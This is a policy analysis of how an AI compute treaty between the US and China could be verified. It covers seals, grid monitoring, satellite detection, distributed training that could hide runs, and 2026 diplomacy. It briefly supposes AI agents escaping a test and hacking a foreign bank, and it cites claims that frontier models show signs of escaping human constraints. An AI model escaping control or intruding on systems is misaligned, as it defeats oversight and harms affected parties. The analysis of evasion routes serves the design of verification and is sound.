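Inspectors have to return to check the seals used in nuclear safeguards. The traditional IAEA seal is a small metal capsule that closes a loop of wire, with a unique pattern of scratches inside. Inspectors remove the seal and send it to Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with photographs taken before the seal was issued. The IAEA sets its inspection goals according to how quickly a government could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year.

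Negotiators could set inspection intervals for AI in the same way. 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performance would take 29 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so monthly visits would barely be enough. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach it in seven hours, before inspectors could get there, so it would need electronic seals that report a break immediately. If the limit were 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the same site would take almost six months, and monthly checks of ordinary seals could catch a secret run well before it finished.

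The seismic network for the nuclear test ban shows how to send readings out of a rival's country. During the Cold War, American experts wanted unattended seismic stations in the Soviet Union but feared that the Soviets would replace the readings with false ones. Encryption would have made forgery difficult, but it would also have kept the Soviets from checking that the stations were sending only seismic data. Gustavus Simmons and others at Sandia National Laboratories found that the stations could send readable data with a cryptographic signature attached. The Soviets could then read everything the stations sent but could not change it without detection.

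Simmons then noticed that the signature itself could hide a short secret message, because some signing methods allow many valid signatures for the same data. The same weakness could affect chips that send out random numbers to renew their licences. Designers can prevent this in signatures by choosing a method that allows only one valid signature per message. Stations in today's test-ban network sign their data and send it to Vienna, and every government that has signed the treaty can receive it. Scientists from different countries began designing the network in 1976, twenty years before the treaty opened for signature, and tested it together several times. AI negotiators are unlikely to have twenty years, but their engineers could begin joint tests without waiting for an agreement.

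### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Seismic stations far outside a country can detect a nuclear explosion there without its government's cooperation, but training a model sends no comparable signal across borders. Ansari adds that radiation detectors at border crossings can find nuclear material but not AI chips, which are not radioactive.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that inspectors can tell power station fuel from bomb material by how enriched the uranium is, but would find no physical trace in a data centre to distinguish permitted from forbidden computations. The second claim is slightly too strong, because training uses electricity in a recognisable pattern while it runs. But once the owner clears a chip's memory, the chip keeps no useful record of the work, whereas inspectors can find specks of enriched uranium years later. Verifying AI therefore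 requires recording equipment that is working and trustworthy at the time of the breach.

Even a perfect record might not show whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear treaties, which use physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, with AI, which has no comparably accepted test for harmful behaviour. This is another reason to limit chips or operations instead of model capabilities.

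Copying makes a breach harder to undo. Inspectors can watch a government destroy a missile, but a government that deletes a model in front of them may have kept another copy. Ansari notes that the largest models take up terabytes, which makes theft somewhat easier to notice. But a government that legitimately owned the model would have many chances to copy it before the inspectors arrived.

Mauricio Baker is more optimistic. In a 2023 study, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises, Baker argues that AI verification could become no harder than nuclear verification has been, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods and institutions in advance. This preparation is important. American engineers began work on equipment for checking Soviet missiles years before the 1987 treaty, but nobody has yet built a complete set of AI verification equipment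 that both Washington and Beijing have examined.

If the two governments reached an agreement before they had such equipment, they would have to rely on cruder methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that suspicion of tampering alone could undermine monitoring. Governments might then have to show each other everything their chips were running, or switch the chips off under a rival's inspection.

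## Finding undeclared data centres as the compute needed falls

Equipment at declared sites cannot detect undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcing an AI agreement into three problems: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, getting all new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are hidden. For each, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the size of training run or chip cluster below which the available methods stop working.

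They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The other two problems concern chips and factories that governments know about. If inspectors cannot tell what a known data centre is doing, they can cut its power, and if they cannot track new chips, governments can stop a handful of factories from making them. Cutting the power works for a forbidden training run of any size. Stopping the factories would become less reliable at very low limits, because a government could then build a secret factory for simpler chips, though that factory would still be easier to find than the hidden clusters. Nothing can replace the search if it fails, and it gets harder as the limit falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more of them to check. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the same work, concludes that the smallest site a search can find determines the smallest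 training run that a pause can prevent.

### What satellites and public records can find

The best public evidence comes from Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use. Public sources identified the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

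Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for the largest sites. It more recently estimated that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, which is more encouraging, but the two figures use different measures.

Satellite analysts find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. Infrared images can also show the heat. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

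The 10-megawatt figure comes from a study in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample of images and missed all four below it. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres. The table combines their assessment with the time each site would need for a forbidden run at 40% of peak performance.

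| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Chance of finding the site from above | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | High, but a disguised site could escape | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | High if nobody disguises it | 3 days | Nearly 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Low | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Very low | Nearly 10 months | 79 years |

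A data centre just small enough to avoid satellite detection could therefore exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three days. It would need almost five years for a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is closer to the present frontier. Satellite detection is good enough to enforce a limit near the frontier, but much too weak to enforce MIRI's limit.

A government could also hide a larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Seismic sensors might detect vibration from underground cooling machinery, but they would have to be nearby, and the owner could dampen the vibration.

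Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a government more likely to hide a data centre underground or disguise it as a factory than to put it underwater. They examined whether a government could run 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater and found that power and cooling would be manageable, but not repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on land, its cluster had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. Some of the most common faults in large AI clusters often require someone to clean or replug a cable by hand. Other countries could also watch the construction, because few shipyards can build the pressure vessels and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. Once the site was running, though, its heat would be unlikely to show at the surface except in shallow, calm water.

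### Following the electricity

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that electricity records would reveal a 100-kilowatt site, because millions of American businesses use similar amounts. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic, even about clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, day and night. Most businesses use far less when closed. In one sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had a load nearly as flat as an AI cluster's.

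Electricity companies already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that they were using about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters. Any large difference meant that someone was stealing power. The utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

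A more careful cheat would pay for the power and put the chips behind a larger business's electricity meter. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much electricity as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for a 16-chip cluster. The table shows how many random inspections of these hosts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years, if the clusters trained a model together using 8-bit arithmetic. The first row applies Parshall's method to MIRI's limit.

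| Size of the secret run (FLOP) | 16-chip clusters needed | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 91,000 |
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,600 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 270 |

The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. With that many inspections, a search for training runs of 10^26 FLOP looks feasible, but a search for runs of 10^24 FLOP does not. Larger clusters are harder to hide because fewer sites use enough power to mask them. Parshall counts only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and smelters, that could mask 20,000 H100s, and inspectors could visit them all.

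These figures assume that inspectors always recognise the chips once inside the right building, and that they can trust the meters. Parshall limits the claim to a government searching its own territory. A government running a secret project could falsify its utilities' records or generate the site's power off the grid. Grid monitoring would therefore help the US and Chinese governments police their own companies much more than it would help them check each other.

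### Purchases, informants and short-notice inspections

A hidden project has to buy chips and hire people, and both leave traces however small the building is. Investigators can look for payments to chip dealers, unexplained orders for cooling equipment and AI researchers who have stopped publishing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that governments could also pose as a secret project to see which chip owners offer to rent to them.

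Whistleblowers may be the most useful source of information about undeclared data centres. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI, with anonymous channels and asylum for the informant's family. Splitting a project among many sites makes it harder to see from above, but it also means more electricians and technicians could report it.

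*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private groups but low against states. An engineer on a secret military project may be too loyal or afraid to report a breach, or may know too little about the project to recognise one.

A tip is of little use if nobody can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. An AI agreement would need members willing to use such a right, since a few days may be enough to remove a small cluster.

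### Why the same model needs less compute each year

Smaller data centres are becoming able to train models that once needed larger ones. Rahman, like MIRI's draft, assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. Rahman's figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training, so it excludes any later speed-up from AI systems that help with research. Chips also perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Together, these rates cut the power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of nearly five each year. A training run that needs a 10-megawatt site today would need about 2 megawatts next year and 0.4 the year after.

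Developers need even less compute if they start from an existing model. Ansari describes a distillation loophole in which a company trains a strong "teacher" model above a compute limit, never releases it, and sells a smaller model that learned from it. A hidden project could use a model from a declared site as its teacher, or download an open-weight model and train it further. Ansari says such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. If the original training took 6 × 10^26 FLOP, 1,000 H100s could do 1% of that in just under six months.

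The heavy reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models can take much more compute than that. Distillation helps a hidden project catch up but not get ahead. Companies could watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

A halt would make slow, secret runs more worthwhile. Normally a developer should avoid a very long run, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. Rahman uses this formula, with each growth rate expressed as a natural logarithm:

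**longest worthwhile run, in years = 1 ÷ (yearly growth in chip performance per dollar + in algorithmic efficiency + in spending)**

At today's growth rates of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 times a year, the natural logarithms sum to 2.67 and the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months, half of Epoch AI's figure of nine months. Under a halt like MIRI's, Rahman assumes growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which extends the limit to about two years. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could then train one model with 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 4.7 × 10^25 at today's rates. The longer run would give authorities more time to find the site, though its developer would also have less reason to hurry.

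### Spreading one run across many sites

Slow connections are less of an obstacle with DiLoCo, a family of training methods that Google DeepMind researchers first published in 2023:

1. Each site receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. The site trains its copy alone for a number of steps, perhaps 20 or 50.
3. It compresses the resulting changes to the weights and sends them to the other sites.
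4. The sites average everyone's changes, update their copies and start again.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes runs that use several clusters from runs that rely on a community of volunteers. The second kind is harder to shut down because no single owner can switch it off.

The largest published training runs conducted over the internet are growing quickly. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which had 10 billion weights, on a trillion words and word pieces, ten times the scale of earlier attempts, according to the newsletter Import AI (2024). That works out at about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. By spring 2026 another group had trained Covenant-72B with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much. This is less than a thousandth of the compute in a frontier run but nearly half the limit in MIRI's draft.

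Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much training someone could do over two years with 16-H100 sites and ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. Two sites with $1.6 million of hardware would pass 10^24 FLOP, and 34 sites with $31 million would pass 10^25. Reaching 10^26 would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, and the resulting model would be only about as good as one from a conventional run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, because small sites lack the memory to hold a large model and training a small one for so long is inefficient.

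The upper figures are very uncertain, since Rahman extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Parshall modified the same simulator, assumed connections ten times faster, and estimated that reaching 10^26 would take only 298 sites. The lower figures matter more for MIRI's proposal, and they are closer to what developers have already done.

Watching internet traffic would probably not expose such a run. Rahman calculates that each site could send less than 40 megabits a second, within the capacity of an average American home connection, and the owner could disguise the timing. Limiting the memory of unregistered clusters would help more. Fifty older A100 chips are slower in total than 16 H100s but have three times the memory, so they can hold a much larger model. Rahman proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and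 estimates that this would raise the cost of a secret 10^25 FLOP run by about half.

A government could instead divide 100,000 H100s among 20 larger buildings, each drawing about 6 megawatts, which is too little for the satellites to detect reliably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a state that already had the chips could hide each building, and could easily afford an extra cost of perhaps 30%. Even with computing output reduced by that much, the 20 sites could complete a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP in about eight months. This is probably the most serious threat to an agreement between major powers, because it would hide a large project in small buildings.

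### When AI systems do the research

Research needs fewer chips than training. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. The study found that developers had worked out about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. No known search method could find every cluster that small. Researchers still have to test promising ideas at a larger scale, where many fail, and those tests are easier to detect.

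For now, a hidden research project also needs rare human experts whom intelligence agencies can watch. If AI systems could do the research themselves, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, IFP's researchers found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less certain how much it would speed up the growth of AI's abilities. Even a modest speed-up would make the threefold annual gain in efficiency an underestimate.

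### Three ways to respond

Governments could lower the compute limit each year to keep pace with better algorithms. This would work at declared sites, where inspectors already know about the chips, but it would make the search for hidden sites harder, as the difference between 2,600 and 91,000 inspections a year shows. If the limit kept falling, it would eventually cover clusters too small for any government to find. It would also bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

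Tracking every new chip would work better, because hidden sites could then contain only chips sold before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments would in principle have to search only once, at the start. Hidden projects would also have no access to more efficient chips, so the power they needed would fall by a factor of three a year instead of five.

The old chips would remain a danger for a long time. A million unaccounted-for chips, each as fast as an H100, could together perform 6 × 10^26 FLOP in about 17 days. A single group is very unlikely to hold them all, but 1% of them would fill a 10,000-chip site. The chips would also wear out slowly. A cluster would lose less than 5% of its chips in ten years at the replacement rate of 0.45% a year reported by one American supercomputing centre, although failures would probably become more common with age.

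The remaining option is to slow the research that makes small clusters more useful. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in five years would achieve as much as one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. Rahman assumes that efficiency would grow by 50% a year under a halt, in which case the same run would match only 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP today. Limits on research could therefore keep a compute limit effective for years, but only if governments could enforce the research limits.

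Scher lists 28 ways to verify such limits and is unsure how well they would work. One of the most promising is to review the code for training runs at declared sites and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret group could still invent a better algorithm, but could not use it on the largest clusters without exposing itself. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff could make it extremely difficult to hide unapproved training. That is plausible in a known laboratory, but Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and inspectors cannot question staff at sites they have not found.

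### How hidden sites affect a halt and hardware limits

Hidden chips are more dangerous under a halt because a secret project, even a slow one, can overtake declared developers who have stopped. If those developers keep improving their models, a secret project with a fraction of their chips will usually lag behind. A halt would deny the secret project stronger models to learn from, but existing models would still give it a good start.

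Limits built into new chips would still apply if the chips were hidden. A stolen chip that needed a weekly licence would soon stop working, and trusted operation counters on chips could be used to total the computation in a run, even if it was spread across several sites. Governments could also lower the amount of computation allowed as algorithms improved, without first having to find each chip. None of this applies to older chips without such controls, so hardware limits still depend on an initial search for those chips. It is also hard to distinguish AI research from other uses of a model at the chip level. A halt has the same problem unless the declared chips are switched off.

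*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the collapse of an agreement is a bigger risk than secret projects and receives less attention. If each side had hidden 1.5% of its chips, as the AI Futures Project assumes, a collapse would let each side use the remaining 98.5%, about 65 times as many, for unrestricted development.

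## Getting the United States and China to agree

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but had not agreed to limit anything. Neither government had announced talks on a halt, a compute threshold or inspections. Their presidents had met three times that year, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen.

### Three meetings in 2026

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May led to a Board of Trade, through which the two countries are negotiating tariff cuts. During the visit, President Xi warned of the "Thucydides trap", the idea that war often follows when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) attributes an agreement on improving communication about AI risks to both the Beijing and Washington meetings, but the practical steps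 came in Washington.

On 20 September, a few days before Xi arrived, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

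The two presidents then took different positions in public. As Roytburg (2026) recounts in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always develop under human control.

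Two days later, both governments announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" but did not say what they were. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, does not use the phrase in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology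 had harmful elements. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's record either. The two governments have not committed to anything under the phrase until they define the guardrails, which they could do at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the incident channel can do

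According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The channel would let either government quickly tell the other that one of its models had caused a serious incident.

A channel for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank's computer systems. Without a warning, Beijing might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The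 channel also relies on each side to report its own failures, and a government embarrassed by an incident could keep quiet.

The channel could support verification later, although it verifies nothing itself. If a power meter raised an alarm, inspectors could use the channel to ask for an explanation before accusing anyone. The two governments could also use it to announce large training runs in advance, which MIRI proposes as an early step toward a treaty.

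### Export controls on both sides

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions aimed at Chinese companies that rent the best American AI chips in foreign data centres because they cannot buy them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

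"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s for all such customers at one data centre or a group of linked ones. Running at 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in 39 days, but would need more than 60 years to complete a frontier training run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The United States has in effect set a compute limit for foreign data centres that serve China, but not for its own companies.

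The timing annoyed Beijing. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent's Treasury was therefore tightening controls on China while he was setting up safety talks with it.

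On 16 October, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

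Washington restricts chips, and its November rule abolished a Biden-era control category for model weights, while Beijing is moving to restrict models and know-how. Both sets of controls will produce records that a verification system could use, since foreign data centres must now identify their Chinese customers and Chinese exporters must register. But each government is collecting this information for its own purposes, and neither has offered to share it.

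### What Chinese officials and experts think

Chinese leaders speak more warmly about international rules than Trump does. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. After Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, the commerce ministry described China's policy as "equal emphasis on development and security" (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*). On 3 November the economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (ifeng, 2026, *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*).

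Some Chinese statements on AI risk have become much stronger. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Prominent Chinese scientists had raised similar concerns earlier. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined Western colleagues in declaring that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

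None of this is an offer. Xi has not said what he means by "human control", which could be a ban on automated AI research or a company keeping an off switch. An essay in Qiushi shows that the Party tolerates an idea, and perhaps that it is preparing members for one, but does not commit the government to inspections.

Chinese officials also have reason to ask whether a slowdown is meant to keep China behind. Amodei's plan to keep US export controls in place during a slowdown lends some support to the charge that pacing is a Cold War tactic. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of an AI organisation that China launched in July.

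The charge applies more to export controls than to pacing. Limits such as Amodei's waiting period would first slow American companies, which are ahead. If China did not join, it would have more time to catch up. But as long as pacing and export controls are proposed together, Beijing has little reason to judge them separately.

### Fear of being locked into second place

Both governments treat AI as a contest they must not lose. Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

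A halt would keep China second to the United States for as long as it lasted, which could be decades. Under MIRI's draft, American companies could go on selling models already trained with hundreds of times the permitted compute, while Chinese companies could not train anything new to match them.

Limits with a shared ceiling create the opposite worry in Washington, because Chinese developers could keep improving until they reached the ceiling. Plan A would even help them by making AI research public. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should be in "a race of catching up with one another" (Madhani, Tang and Price, 2026, *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi but says little*). A shared ceiling would fit that description well, but it would be hard to persuade an American president who has promised to stay ahead to accept it.

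On the whole, this fear is a stronger objection to a halt than to safeguards and verification. The United States would be giving up a lead that MIRI put at around six months over the nearest Chinese company, whereas under a halt China would have to accept second place indefinitely. That changes if a six-month lead is enough for the United States to automate AI research and pull far ahead. An American government that believed this would refuse either arrangement, while a Chinese government might prefer even an unequal halt to losing the race.

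### The gap in compute

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, roughly 14 million H100-equivalents against two million. The same rule can therefore affect the two countries very differently.

| Rule | United States (14 million) | China (2 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Each may use 15% of its chips for AI research | 2.1 million | 300,000 |
| Each may use up to 300,000 chips for AI research | 300,000, or about 2% of its total | 300,000, or 15% of its total |
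| Halt, with chips still serving customers | None for frontier research, 14 million for customers | None for frontier research, 2 million for customers |

China would object to limiting each country to the same share of its chips, since that would preserve America's sevenfold advantage, and American companies would object to the same numerical limit for both countries because it would cost them far more. The two governments would have to bargain over a limit in between. They would also have to agree on how many chips each country has, when estimates of smuggled chips alone vary by more than a million.

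A halt avoids the argument over research because both countries would have the same very low limit. American companies would still have the advantage in compute. They could run seven times as many copies of existing models, and if the halt collapsed they would restart with seven times the chips. But negotiators would have one fewer number to settle, so the compute gap is a bigger obstacle to verified limits than to a halt.

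Export controls make this obstacle worse. Loosening them is one of Xi's main requests, yet AI safety talks have so far left them out. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies were ordering few because they wanted to build their own. If he is right, American chips are becoming a weaker inducement for China, and the Chinese chips that replace them are harder for other countries to count.

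### Military use

Bessent made the most specific claim about the Shenzhen meeting when he told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but not military decisions. Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

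Inspectors could hardly check such a promise, because the same software can recommend a strike to an officer or order one directly, and a government could switch between the two in wartime. But the promise does not require anyone to limit training, so the two governments could keep it whether they halt AI development, agree to verified limits or make no further agreement.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would find it much harder to give up better models. In the same interview, Bessent called the lead of American AI companies the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks. Officials who think this way will oppose a halt more strongly than a slower pace, because a halt would also stop work on new defensive models. They would also fear that the other side was training in secret while their own tools fell behind. A limit close to the frontier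 would allow defensive work, but generals would still want their own data centres exempt. A large enough exemption would make the limit meaningless.

### Secrecy

Secrecy is a bigger problem for verified limits than for a halt in which the chips are switched off. Inspectors can confirm that a building is drawing no power without learning anything about the work once done there. To confirm that a running site has stayed under a limit, they need records of its traffic, samples of its computations and equipment on the premises. China's reaction to Nvidia's H20 chip showed that it readily suspects foreign hardware.

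Existing laws would also hinder inspections. The United States can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if the technology never leaves the country. China's draft list could create the same problem for foreign inspectors who need to see how a Chinese cluster works. Both governments would have to write exceptions for inspectors.

Congress might respond to an AI agreement as it did to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 1998 law that carried out the convention let the president deny a short-notice inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention allows no refusal. A similar clause in an AI law would give China an excuse to claim the same right, and each government could then refuse to open the sites its rival most wanted to inspect.

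A halt loses much of its advantage if it also restricts research. Officials would then have to interview scientists and examine experimental code, which companies and armed forces protect at least as carefully as their data centres.

### Disagreement about the danger

Trump and his advisers talk about AI mostly as an industry to lead and a weapon to guard against. Others in both countries think it could escape human control, a view expressed in the Qiushi essay. The disagreement exists within each country as well as between the two governments.

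This disagreement is a much bigger obstacle to a halt than to limits on AI development. A government has little reason to stop its most valuable new industry unless it believes that continuing could be catastrophic. It might accept limits for more ordinary reasons, such as preventing cyberattacks, learning what its rival is doing or avoiding a war over a misunderstanding.

Even terminology complicates an agreement. The White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's report from Shenzhen still uses "artificial intelligence". Since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, a ban on superintelligence like the one MIRI wants could be read as covering every chatbot. Negotiators would do better to define the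 limits in chips or FLOP.

### Politics at home

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. The AI issues voters heard about were mostly domestic. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). These concerns support the case for domestic rules more than the case for a treaty with China.

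Congress has also been pushing for stricter chip controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to rented computing. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive who had run Megaspeed, the company investigators suspect of diverting chips. In this political climate, a president who loosened chip controls in exchange for inspections would face attacks from both parties.

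A treaty with China would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, almost certainly including many Republicans. A president can make an executive agreement alone, but the next president can drop it, as Trump did with the nuclear agreement with Iran. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so Beijing would have to decide whether to open its data centres for an agreement that might last two years.

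Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A halt meant to last decades cannot depend on both men staying in power. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working groups and military contacts from the September summit as an attempt to make stability less personal and more durable.

Xi faces no Senate vote and no competitive election, so China could approve an agreement more quickly than the United States could. The lack of domestic opposition also makes Chinese promises harder for outsiders to trust. An American company that broke the rules would worry about journalists, courts and hostile members of Congress, while a Chinese company that did so with its government's approval would worry mainly about foreign intelligence agencies. American negotiators would therefore want more intrusive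 checks in China than Chinese negotiators might think they needed in the United States, and would have trouble justifying the difference.

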